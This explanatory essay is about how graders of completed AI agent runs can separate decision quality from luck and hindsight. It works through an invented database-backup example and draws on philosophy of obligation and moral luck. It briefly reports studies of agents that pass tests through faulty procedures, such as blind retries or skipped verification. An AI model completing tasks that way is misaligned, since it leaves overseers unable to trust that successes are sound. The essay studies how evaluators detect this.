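# Hindsight and outcome knowledge in grading completed AI agent runs

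## What does the grader of a finished run know that the agent did not?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. The model reads the task, calls a tool such as a database or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next action, continuing until it stops or uses up its budget. A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions on one task, and the transcript is its written record. A grader then scores the run. The grader may be a person, a second language model acting as an AI judge, or a reward function, which is code that turns the run into a number.

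Graders nearly always work after a run has finished, so they know how it ended and often know other things the agent could not see while it was acting. Some of this knowledge helps them judge fairly, but some of it misleads them.

How much a grader knows about a run depends partly on whether it examines the transcript, the outcome or both. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the state of the environment at the end of the run. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. According to the guide, it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

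Developers score runs for several purposes. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward that shapes the agent's later behaviour. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for the result alone gives every action in the run the same credit. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists comparing models and filtering synthetic training data among the uses of AI judges' verdicts. Scores also help developers certify a new version before release, and OpenAI recommends graded traces, its term for transcripts with scores attached, for catching regressions, where a new version fails at something the old one could do. After an accident, an investigator reading the transcript to find out what went wrong needs to know everything that happened, while someone deciding whether the agent chose well may need to set part of it aside.

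### The backup case

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer table to a new database. It loads the latest nightly backup into the new database and then deletes the old table, so any records missing from the backup are lost. One backup in five is incomplete. Before it starts, the agent can ask the backup service for a status report, which takes a second. If the report reads "failed", the agent makes a fresh backup and every record survives. But for one in ten incomplete backups, at random, the report wrongly reads "complete".

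An agent that checks the status first therefore loses data in 2% of runs (one fifth times one tenth), compared with 20% for an agent that skips the check. All these numbers are invented. In this example, the agent has read them in the service's documentation, so it knows the odds and lacks only the facts about tonight's backup.

### Four kinds of extra knowledge

A grader who reviews a run that ended in data loss can know things the agent did not when it acted: how chance events turned out, facts hidden from the agent, what happened later in the run, and what an answer key or rubric contains.

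The grader knows the results of chance events that had not yet happened when the agent chose. The status report goes wrong at random, so however careful the agent was, it could not have predicted whether the report would be wrong on this call. The grader, reading the transcript the next morning, knows that it was.

Some facts already exist during the run but are hidden from the agent. The rows were missing from the backup when the agent started work, and a grader with access to the file can open it and count the rows. Most theory of agents starts from this situation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for training and testing agents, treats the true state of the environment as something the agent cannot observe directly, so the agent must choose based on its history, which is what it has seen and done so far, in order.

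Even a grader who never learns the final result learns from the run's later steps. If the agent counts the rows in the new database ten steps after the deletion and finds too few, anyone who has read that far sees the earlier steps differently. Liu and colleagues measured this effect on AI judges. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and picked moments at which an agent held an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool before putting it down. Six models each scored whether the agent's next action had helped to achieve the goal, once from the transcript up to that action and once from the whole run, with success and failure labels masked. All six gave higher scores when they saw the whole run, and one model's average rose from 0.41 to 0.59. All the runs in this comparison had succeeded, so the higher scores may well be more accurate about whether the action helped,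 but they don't measure whether it was a sensible choice at the time.

The record can even extend past the agent's last observation. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an AI judge works from recordings of a computer's screen. Each recording includes one extra step after the agent's final decision, with a screenshot of the end state that the agent had no chance to act on.

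Answer keys and rubrics come from the people who set the task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge receives the question, the known correct answer with its acceptable variants, and the agent's final message, and must choose one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect or no choice. An agent that weighed conflicting sources sensibly but leaned the wrong way is marked incorrect. Keys can also contain requirements that the agent was not told about. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a task might ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests looked for it at a particular path. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, the grader rejected "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…". The model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and put the model in a less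 restrictive harness (the software that connects it to its tools).

An agent can also have information that the grader lacks. For example, one version of the judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* works without the agent's reasoning or the code the agent ran.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Checking the backup takes a second and cuts the risk of loss to a tenth. Given what the agent knows, checking is therefore a good decision and skipping the check is a bad one, though either can turn out well or badly.

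| | Data survive | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent checks first** | Good decision, good outcome: 98% of these runs | Good decision, bad outcome: 2% |
| **Agent skips the check** | Bad decision, good outcome: 80% of these runs | Bad decision, bad outcome: 20% |

If four out of five agents that skip a check succeed anyway, a grader who looks only at the result will pass all four. Similar cases occur in real evaluations. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents had repaired real software faults well enough to pass the tests. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", runs that reached a working repair through blind retries, missing verification or similar disorder. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. They assigned the label using a cut-off in a quality score. The score measures how orderly a run was and how closely it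 resembled other successful runs, not how likely it was to fail, so some Lucky Passes may have been untidy but safe enough. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that complete the task through a faulty procedure. In its airline tasks, an AI judge flagged 131 such runs by three models, and a manual check confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

A grader that sees too little of the transcript can barely tell these cases from clean runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. When the fault did not damage the final state, an AI judge that saw only the request and the agent's last reply flagged 45% of the faulty runs and about 40% of the clean originals.

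The opposite case, a good decision with a bad outcome, is easiest to study when the experimenter controls the luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) scripted runs for all four combinations of good or bad decision and good or bad outcome. In each run, an agent used one of two interchangeable tools for a routine task, and Nakayashiki assigned a success or a temporary error. A log of past runs put the better tool's success rate between 80% and 93% and the worse tool's between 50% and 70%, a gap wide enough that one more failure could not make the better tool the worse choice. Yet when a language model had in memory a lesson it had written after a chance failure of the better tool, it chose the worse tool for 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% when it had an irrelevant note. Most of the effect arose where the log did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure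 could reasonably look like a sign of a current fault.

### Decision quality

To grade the decision apart from its luck, one needs a measure that stays the same however a particular run turns out. Let h be the agent's history at the moment of choice, a the action it takes, and U the value of the result. Decision quality is then

Q(h,a) = E[U | h,a]

Q(h,a) is the average value of the result over all the ways the run could continue from h after action a, each weighted by its probability. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected return given the current history and action, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Q(h,a) also depends on how the agent acts after a, since a sound first step is worth little if the agent gets the second wrong.

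In the backup case, let U be 1 if the records survive and 0 if they do not, ignoring the second that the check takes. Then Q(h, check) = 0.98 and Q(h, skip) = 0.80. Both values hold in every run, including the 2% of runs with a check that still lose the records. If a grader takes one run with the check and one without, and ranks the two decisions by realised U, the results tie in 78.8% of such pairs and do not separate the decisions. The agent that checked comes out ahead in 19.6% of pairs, and the agent that skipped comes out ahead in 1.6%, which reverses the correct ranking.

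A log records the realised U but not Q, which has to be worked out from many repeated runs or from knowledge of how the environment works. Real transcripts usually lack the odds that the invented case supplies.

Suppose the grader has opened the backup file and knows whether it was complete. If it was, checking and skipping both score 1, since the data would have survived either way. If it was not, checking scores 0.9 and skipping scores 0. This grader will find skipping faultless in four runs out of five. Weighting the two cases by the odds the agent faced, 0.8 and 0.2, again gives averages of 0.98 for checking and 0.80 for skipping. Ebi and colleagues prove that averaging recovers the original scores in this way for any signal about the hidden state. A training algorithm can therefore give such a signal to its critic, the component that estimates values, without biasing the average direction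 in which it pushes the agent. The result applies to averages over many runs, so it doesn't help a grader who must judge a single run.

### What the agent could have found out

So far, the agent could learn about the backup only by checking its status. In this version, it can also run a restore test, in which it loads the backup into a scratch database and counts the rows before deleting anything. The test takes an hour and always exposes an incomplete backup. In one run, the agent checked the status, read "complete", went ahead with the deletion without running the test, and lost the data.

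The agent's information consisted of the word "complete" and the known error rate of the status report. The spectator's information, which is everything the grader knows, includes the missing rows. Those rows may also have been obtainable information, meaning something the agent had not learned but could have found out at reasonable cost before acting. Whether an hour is a reasonable cost depends on the stakes. Adding the restore test to every migration removes a 2% chance of loss, which is worth $2,000 per migration on average if the table is worth $100,000. The hour's delay is then worth accepting if it costs $500, but not if it shuts a shop and costs $10,000. A grader can include the restore test in the formula as one more action, with its cost subtracted from U, and so assess the failure to inquire on the same history as everything else.

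*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the psychological research, reports that many countries allow a court to judge a defendant only on what he or she could reasonably have known at the time. Moral philosophers disagree about how far a duty to inquire extends.

Records can show some of what was obtainable. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents, includes questions about whether a named employee could have known a given fact by a given date, and derives the answers from access rights and time stamps. The answer may be no because the employee lacked permission to open the relevant document or because the document did not yet exist. These records show whether the employee could have looked, but not whether looking was worth the effort.

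### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and moral luck

If two agents check the status, read "complete" and go ahead, and only one loses the data, a grader who knows the odds and still rates that agent's decision lower shows outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports experiments that found this bias in people, and explains when letting the result affect the rating is an error. When the judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, the result adds no information about the quality of the choice, so it should not change the rating. But a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks.

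Hindsight bias affects the grader's estimate of the odds. A grader who has seen the loss feels that a false "complete" was likely, perhaps one run in four, and that any competent agent would have guarded against it. Roese and Vohs define the bias as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before. In one of their examples, a physician sees a tumour on a recent X-ray and testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one, though the earlier one looks fine to the unaided eye. The inflated estimate can lower the rating of the decision even if the rest of the grader's reasoning is sound. Making the grader use the true figure of 2% would correct this error but not outcome bias. Roese and Vohs do consider hindsight appropriate for current actions and future plans. The company in the backup case may well introduce restore tests after the loss,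 but this would not show that the agent had chosen badly.

Suppose two agents skip the check and one of them destroys the customer records. A grader may agree that both decisions were equally bad and carried the same 20% risk, yet hold that the agent that did the damage deserves more blame. If the grader is right, this is resultant moral luck, a difference in credit or blame that comes only from how an action happened to turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a similar case, in which two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver finds a child in the road. The control principle opposes treating the drivers differently, because it holds that moral assessment should depend only on factors within a person's control. Outcome bias is a mistake by definition, but philosophers still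 dispute whether resultant moral luck is one too.

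## Should an action be judged by the facts or by what the agent could know?

Any measure of decision quality depends on which information the grader counts. A grader could judge a decision by all the facts, including those discovered afterward. Moral philosophers have long argued over the similar question of what a person ought to do when she does not know everything that matters.

Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) sets out three answers from Michael Zimmerman's book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008). On the objective view, an agent ought to do what is in fact best. On the subjective view, it ought to do what it believes is best. On the prospective view, it ought to choose the option with the greatest expectable value. An option's expectable value is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how far the agent's evidence justifies expecting it.

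Suppose the agent in the backup case skips the status check because it believes, despite the documentation, that backups never fail. It passes on the subjective view because it did what it believed best, but fails on the prospective view because its evidence did not support its belief about backups. On the objective view, the verdict depends on whether that night's backup was complete.

### Jackson's drug case

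Philosophers often test these views on a type of case that Donald Regan introduced in 1980. Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gave it a medical setting. Smith uses Zimmerman's version.

Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can give him drug A, B or C, or no drug. She knows that B would cure him partially and that without a drug he would become permanently incurable. One of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him. The cure is A, but her evidence gives A and C an even chance of being the cure.

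| Option | Possible outcomes and their values | Expectable value | Value in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), even odds | −25 | 50 |
| **Drug B** | Partial cure (40), certain | 40 | 40 |
| **Drug C** | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), even odds | −25 | −100 |
| **No drug** | Permanent illness (0), certain | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of A is half of 50 plus half of −100, or −25. Jill should plainly give B, even though she knows it is not the best option. One of A and C would do John more good, but she cannot tell which. With these values, A would have a higher expected value than B only if she were more than 93% sure that A was the cure.

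On the objective view, Jill ought to give drug A, which would be reckless given what she knows. The subjective view as Zimmerman words it does no better, because there is no drug she believes to be the best and so nothing she ought to do. A subjectivist can fix this by asking which option is best given Jill's beliefs about the risks, but the revised view differs from the prospective view only when those beliefs don't match her evidence.

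Checking the backup is like choosing drug B, because it is never the best option given the facts. If the backup is complete, the agent would do best to delete the old table at once and save the second that the check takes. If the backup is incomplete, the agent would do best to make a fresh one without asking for a report that might be wrong. A grader who applied the objective view strictly would therefore fault every agent that checked.

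The objective view also needs facts about what the other options would have led to, and these may not exist. If an agent skips the check and loses the data, there may be no fact about whether checking would have saved it, because the status report errs at random and there may be no fact about what it would have shown. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of objective consequentialism "highly dubious", and two of the three ways he considers to rescue the view introduce probabilities.

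### Wrong but blameless

Objectivists usually answer the drug case by separating wrongness from blame. On their view, Jill acts wrongly if she gives B, because John ends up worse off than he could have been, but nobody should blame her. A colleague who gave A on a hunch would act rightly but deserve blame for gambling with John's life. This reply makes rightness depend on how the patient fares, which is what a good doctor cares about.

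Zimmerman argues against this reply in defending the prospective view. People who do wrong blamelessly usually don't know that they are doing wrong, but if the objective view is true, Jill knows for certain that giving B is wrong and gives it anyway. Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. Since Jill is conscientious and deliberately gives B, he concludes that giving B cannot be wrong and that the objective view is false. He also rejects the compromise on which Jill "objectively" ought to give A and "subjectively" ought to give B, because she asked one question about what to do, and two answers leave her without guidance.

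An objectivist can answer that conscientious people care how badly they might go wrong as well as how likely they are to. B is certain to fall short of the best option by 10, while A has even odds of falling short by nothing or by 150, an average of 75. Someone who wants to keep her expected shortfall low will therefore give B, even while calling it wrong. Ranking options by expected shortfall always gives the same order as ranking them by expectable value, because each option's expectable value is subtracted from the same average for the best option. So for a grader who wants to rank decisions, this part of the dispute is largely about which word to use.

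One of Smith's two objections to Zimmerman's argument starts from Zimmerman's claim that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong. So Jill may give B even if she thinks it 99.998% likely that the objective view is true, and is therefore almost certain that she is acting wrongly. Smith sees no good reason why being almost certain of this should be acceptable when believing it outright is not.

Smith's other objection is that the same argument also counts against the prospective view. Harry, a physician, is treating Renee for a tremor. He can do nothing or give one of two treatments, and he knows the possible outcomes but not their odds. The worst result of doing nothing scores −30, because Renee keeps the tremor and loses the use of her right foot. The treatments could leave her without the use of a hand, and their worst results score −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry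 that doing nothing does not have the greatest expectable value, but not which treatment does. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, to rule out the worst results. He would then be knowingly doing what the prospective view forbids, just as Jill knowingly did what the objective view forbids. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the prospective view should then be replaced by a rule of minimising the worst possible loss. Smith calls that conclusion wild and takes it to show that the argument is faulty. She claims to have refuted only this way of establishing the prospective view as the one true account of obligation, not the view itself.

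Some utilitarians turn to expected utility because nobody can know which act will actually turn out best. Fred Feldman argues that this change does not answer the objection that their theory is impractical.

Harry's case shows a problem with estimating Q(h,a) from repeated runs. Smith gives odds that the colleague might have had in mind. On those odds, doing nothing is worth −24 and one of the treatments is worth 7. A grader who could replay Harry's choice a thousand times would find this gap and mark him down for it. The replays would remove the luck of any single case, but they would also reveal odds that Harry could not have known. The agent in the backup case had read the odds in the documentation. If an agent has not seen the odds, a grader who estimates Q from repeated runs is using spectator's information, even if it never looks at how the run being graded ended. On the prospective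 view, the grader should use the odds that the agent's own evidence supported.

### The agent's judgment and the spectator's

All three views start from a list of options and a description of the situation. The moral philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for decades that producing that description is a large part of what an agent has to do.

*The Power of Example* (1986) criticises philosophers who reason about ethics mainly from episodes in novels. The action in a novel is complete, and the author has already settled what matters in it. Readers of *Crime and Punishment* have to reach a view of Raskolnikov, but they don't have to decide whether to turn him in. People who must act get no such help, because "our lives are not pre-packaged into cases of moral dilemmas". They may not notice that a situation calls for a decision, and if they do, they still have to work out what kind of situation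 it is before they can apply any principle.

Principles don't determine exactly what to do either. "Principles do not give us algorithms for living", O'Neill wrote in *Practical Principles & Practical Judgment* (2001). The difficulty, she wrote in *Normativity and Practical Judgement* (2007), is that "norms are indeterminate while acts are particular and determinate". A rule against losing customer data doesn't specify which command to run next. On one account in the 2007 article, practical judgment is the search for an act that satisfies several norms at once. An agent moving a database, for example, must find a way to protect the records, finish in reasonable time and stay within its permissions.

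A spectator's task differs from an agent's. In her 2018 book *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill contrasts judgment of a situation "already present to be judged" with judgment that shapes an act "yet to be done". Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, quotes an explanation of why the second cannot work like the first: "we cannot pick out future act-tokens". An act-token is a single act performed at a particular time, as opposed to a kind of act. A spectator can pick out the act-token to be judged, but an agent who is still deciding cannot, because the act hasn't happened yet.

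Dunn accepts that practical judgment is forward-looking and disagrees with O'Neill mainly about Kant. Kant describes two uses of judgment, placing a given case under a known rule and finding a rule for a given case. O'Neill holds that practical judgment is neither. Dunn thinks that a merely possible act can count as a given case, and that practical judgment therefore belongs to the first use, with help from the second.

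A review of O'Neill's *From Principles to Practice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* makes the more damaging objection that agents also take up the spectator's position when deciding what to do. Someone who has to break bad news, for example, may picture the conversation in advance and ask whether they come across as tactful or boorish. This seems right, and it means that the two kinds of judgment mix more than O'Neill allows. But the person planning the conversation has to guess how the listener will react, while someone looking back on it knows.

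O'Neill was writing about people and novels, but a grader reading a transcript is in much the same position as her reader. The run is over, and the episode already has a beginning, an end and often a label such as "data loss". The grader still has to choose how to describe what the agent did, and any act has many true descriptions. *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* (2004) uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm up and down, which pumps water into a cistern, which poisons the people in a house. "Pumping water" and "poisoning the inhabitants" are both true of the same movement.

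The command that deleted the old customer table can be described in two ways. "The agent removed the old table after loading the backup" is true. If the backup was incomplete, "the agent destroyed the only full copy of the customer records" is also true. After a loss, the grader is likely to use the second description, which is nearly a verdict, even though the agent could not have known that it applied. If the backup had been complete, that description would have been false, and probably nobody would have singled out the step. Hindsight thus affects both how the grader describes the act and which of the run's many steps the grader treats as the decision.

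Leaving out the final result doesn't fix this if the description of the action already reflects it. A fairer description uses only what the agent had in its history: it deleted the original, relying on a status report that misses one incomplete backup in ten. This still states the risk the agent took, and a grader can use the same words whether or not the data survived.

### The adviser who knows more

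Better information sometimes seems to settle what an agent ought to do, even when the agent lacks it. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses ten miners trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, while flood water rises. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, everyone survives, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, one miner drowns. Given an even chance for each shaft, five miners die on average if the rescuers block one, so they ought to block neither.

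But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are certainly in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft after all. Kolodny and MacFarlane keep the cautious verdict and deny that modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", is always valid. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) also rejects the rule, arguing that the meaning of "ought" depends on how the context divides up the possibilities.

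Suppose an engineer who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "You ought to block A." She seems to be correcting their answer to the same question. Yet if "ought" meant "ought, given the rescuers' evidence", her statement would be false when she began to speak. The rescuers already know what their own evidence supports, and they ask her because they want to know what is in fact best. Objectivists can easily explain this by saying that the engineer knows what the rescuers ought to do and the rescuers don't.

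Defenders of the prospective view can reply that the engineer's words change the evidence. Once the rescuers have heard and believed her, blocking A has the greatest expectable value, and the two views agree. The blog post *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) makes a similar point about an adviser who knows everything, who would not tell people merely to "block a shaft" if they would then block the wrong one. Saying which shaft to block changes the circumstances in which they act. But the reply doesn't explain why the engineer's statement sounds true before anyone has taken it in, and objectivism is stronger on that point.

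Even so, this gives a grader little reason to judge a finished run by all the facts. The engineer's knowledge matters to the rescuers because they can still act on it. A grader who finds the missing rows the next morning is too late to advise this agent, though they can still advise whoever runs the next migration.

### Culpable ignorance

If the engineer had been standing at the pithead all along and the rescuers had never thought to ask her, few people would accept "we didn't know" as an excuse. In earlier work on culpable ignorance, Holly Smith called the failure to find out a "benighting act" and the later mistake an "unwitting wrongful act". With this distinction, a grader can judge the failure to find out separately, by what the agent knew when it could still have looked.

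Whether the agent should have looked for more information depends on what that information could have changed. If Jill could run a laboratory test that identified the cure with certainty, she would always achieve 50 instead of 40, so the test is worth 10 to her. She ought to run it if the cost and delay come to 3, and may reasonably skip it if they come to 12. A test that could not change her prescription would be worth nothing to her, even if she learned a lot from it.

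The same reasoning applies to the version of the backup case with the hour-long restore test. The 2% risk of loss is an average over all migrations, but this agent had already read "complete" when it chose. Since 82% of reports read "complete", its risk at that point was 0.02 divided by 0.82, or about 2.4%. The table was worth $100,000, so the restore test was worth about $2,440.

If the delay would have cost only $500, the agent was at fault for not knowing about the missing rows, and the mistake was just as bad in the runs where the backup turned out to be complete. If the delay would have shut the shop and cost $10,000, going ahead was the better decision, even if the records were lost. The grader doesn't need to know what was in the backup in either case.

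Here the agent could have run the test when it chose to delete, so the prospective view needs no separate rule about ignorance. Smith notes that Zimmerman counts only the information immediately available to an agent. On that reading, the agent's evidence doesn't include the missing rows, but it does include the possibility of looking for them.

The fault and the harmful action can occur at different steps when the agent closes off a source of information earlier in the run. Suppose that at step 3 it sets its tools to cut off long messages, and so misses a warning at the end of one that status reports have been unreliable all week. With the warning, the risk of loss at step 10 would be 20%, and the restore test would be worth $20,000, twice the cost of shutting the shop. Without it, the agent sees a risk of 2.4% and reasonably deletes the table. Any fault lies at step 3, and only if the agent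 had reason then to expect that the ends of messages might matter. If it had none, the grader may have to look further back, to an instruction the agent ignored or a manual it never opened. If no earlier step gave the agent a reason to look, it is not to blame for its ignorance, though the people who set up the system may still be at fault.

A harder question is whether an agent at fault at step 3 should be blamed for the lost records or only for cutting off the messages. Another agent might cut them off just as carelessly but lose nothing because it had a complete backup. Blaming the first agent more means accepting resultant moral luck, which philosophers have disputed since Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams first wrote about it.

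## Can luck change how much credit or blame an agent deserves?

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976 and expected it to sound like a contradiction. Thomas Nagel's reply raised a puzzle that philosophers are still trying to solve. It comes from three claims:

1. The control principle is true: people deserve moral assessment only for what depends on factors under their control. Two people therefore deserve the same assessment if they differ only in things that neither controlled.
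2. A negligent driver who kills a child deserves more blame than an equally negligent driver who meets nobody on the road.
3. The two drivers differ only in whether a child ran out, which neither of them controlled.

These claims cannot all be true. The third is part of the story, so either the control principle or the ordinary practice of blaming the unlucky driver more has to go. (How firmly people hold to that practice is a matter for experiments.)

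Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, finds it hard to give up either the principle that people should be judged only for what they control or the practice of judging them partly by how things turn out. The principle keeps seeming right in new cases, because learning that someone lacked control weakens the urge to blame them. But the practice is more than a passing reaction to bad news. Someone who has carelessly left a baby in a running bath knows, before reaching the top of the stairs and finding out what happened, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. A grader could likewise decide, before opening a transcript, to mark a skipped check more harshly if data were lost, so the practice need not involve hindsight bias.

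Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck. Constitutive luck affects what sort of person someone is, including their temperament and abilities. Circumstantial luck affects the situations they face. Nagel's example is a man who became an officer in a concentration camp but might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, and resultant luck is luck in how their actions turn out. If the control principle rules out praise and blame for anything that depends on these four kinds of luck, people can be praised or blamed for almost nothing.

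Resultant luck matters most in grading finished runs. Developers can largely equalise circumstances by giving every agent the same tasks, and an agent's constitution is what they are trying to measure. Causal luck affects every action of every agent, so it gives no reason to score one run differently from another. But the result comes after the agent has chosen and before the grader scores the choice. For a grader, the missing rows in the earlier backup example work like resultant luck. They may look like circumstantial luck because they were missing before the agent started, but the agent would have seen the same things and faced the same choice if the backup had been complete.

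### Gauguin and the lorry driver

Williams describes a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great painter. According to Williams, the outcome helps determine whether the choice was justified. If so, the prospective view leaves something out, because on that view the choice was already justified or unjustified when he left.

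Nagel doubts that Gauguin's case is one of moral luck. If becoming a great painter doesn't let Gauguin justify himself to others, his success determines only how he feels about his own life, and those feelings need not be moral ones. In a 1993 postscript, Williams accepted that something like the control principle is built into morality. He concluded that morality matters less than people suppose, because luck can affect the wider question of how to live.

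His other case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes it as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. A bystander may be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver regrets it as something he did, and he may want to make amends.

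Nagel doesn't count a faultless driver's accident as moral bad luck, because the driver has nothing to reproach himself for. Bad luck can increase the driver's blame only if he was at fault in some way, such as by neglecting his brakes. An agent that checked the backup and still lost the data is like the faultless driver, so the dispute mainly concerns agents that skipped the check. Nagel does allow that failure can turn a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one in large gambles such as starting a revolution, but a routine migration with known odds is hardly a gamble of that kind.

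### Replies that keep the control principle

One way to keep the principle is to explain the ordinary practice as a response to limited evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Norvin Richards, among others. Observers rarely know how committed a gunman was to killing, and a hit is some evidence that he was serious. The result changes what observers know about him but not what he deserves. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who takes a similar view, imagines two equally negligent drivers, one of whom causes a death. Once she knows luck's role in both cases, she is no more indignant with one driver than with the other.

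Wolf (2001) adds in *The Moral of Moral Luck* that people are more likely to hear about negligence when it has done harm. A company that reads transcripts only after data losses likewise never sees the four in five skipped checks that turned out fine.

This explains well why people blame the unlucky more, but it doesn't justify the practice. If the result counts only as evidence, it should stop counting once the judge has better evidence. A grader who can read in the transcript that the agent skipped the check doesn't need the data loss as evidence of that. The philosopher David Lewis makes a similar point about criminal law in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*. He considers the idea that courts punish success because wholehearted attempts succeed more often, and objects that success is unreliable evidence of wholeheartedness. If older criminals were more wholehearted on average,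 punishing people in proportion to their age might be more accurate, but it would still be unjust.

Michael Zimmerman, who defends the prospective view, distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. The driver who hits a child is responsible for more things than the other driver, including a death, but is not more blameworthy. A grader can likewise note the loss of the customer table in the incident record but give the same score for skipping the check whether or not the table survived.

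Matthew Talbert argued in 2024 that results don't affect how much blame a person deserves. Suppose two assassins each shoot a victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In a second case, the victim is hardier, and it takes both bullets to kill him. Theories of causation differ on which case has each assassin contributing more to the death. If results affected the degree of blame, people would have to settle that dispute before they knew how much to blame the assassins, which Talbert finds implausible.

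Zimmerman also extends his view to luck in circumstances, where it is much less convincing. He imagines that George kills Henry over an insult, while Georg would have killed Henrik for the same reason but is deaf and never hears the insult. Zimmerman thinks Georg is as blameworthy as George, even though there may be nothing Georg is responsible for. Nathan Hanna gives a counterexample to a simple version of this test, which judges people by what they would have done in other circumstances. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at McDonald's, and he avoids driving past the restaurant because he would give in. The test makes him as blameworthy as if he had broken his promise, which can't be right. Defenders can refine the test, but a grader comparing two agents that both skipped the check doesn't need it, because both made the same choice.

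### Accepting that results matter

Michael Moore rejects the control principle instead. He points out that people resent others more for causing harm than for only risking it, and feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves than when they only risk it. In his view, the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks that Nagel uses "luck" and "control" in unusual senses. A gunman whose bullet flies straight has controlled the killing in the ordinary sense, although he didn't control the wind. People usually reserve "luck" for freakish events, such as a sudden gale that blows the bullet off course.

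In this ordinary sense, an agent that skips the check and loses the data has not been especially unlucky, since that happens one time in five. Moore is right that such an agent can't excuse the loss as a freak accident. But an agent that skips the check and loses nothing hasn't had an unusual result either, and Moore still has to explain why the two agents deserve different amounts of blame.

It is also hard to say how much the result should matter. Nagel suggests that blame for negligence seems to be the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would make blame zero whenever no harm resulted, which would excuse every skipped check that turned out well. If "seriousness" meant expected harm instead, the lucky agent would still be blamed, but luck would no longer make any difference. Steven Sverdlik doubts that there is an easy way to complete such a theory.

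Michael Otsuka offers a more limited version, in which results can increase blame only for people who could have avoided blame altogether. On his view, a careful driver who hits a dog is not to blame, but a reckless driver who kills one is more to blame than a reckless driver who hits nothing. An agent that checked the status and acted reasonably on the answer would therefore not be to blame, even if it lost every record.

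Robert Hartman's argument is a stronger challenge to the control principle. Sneezy, Off-Target and Bulls-Eye all set out to commit murder. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, a bird intercepts Off-Target's bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman assumes that circumstantial moral luck exists and that Sneezy is therefore less blameworthy than Off-Target. Luck separates Off-Target from Bulls-Eye in much the same way, so he concludes that Bulls-Eye deserves the most blame. One can reply that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy because both had formed the same plan and intention. This seems the better answer here, but it doesn't settle cases such as the camp officer, in which different circumstances produced different choices.

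### Taking responsibility

Wolf looks for a position between these two. She accepts that the two negligent drivers are equally blameworthy, but finds it disturbing to suppose they should feel the same. The driver who killed a child has nightmares and wants to help the child's family. The other reads about the accident, has his brakes fixed at once and sleeps well. Neither reaction seems wrong for the driver who has it. If they swapped reactions, the driver who killed the child would seem appalling and the other perhaps unbalanced.

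She explains the difference by an unnamed virtue, which is taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what strict fault requires. Someone who breaks a vase should offer to pay for it even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. A bystander who made the same offer would be generous, but nobody would expect it. Similarly, because of the death, the first driver should do and feel things that the second driver has no reason to.

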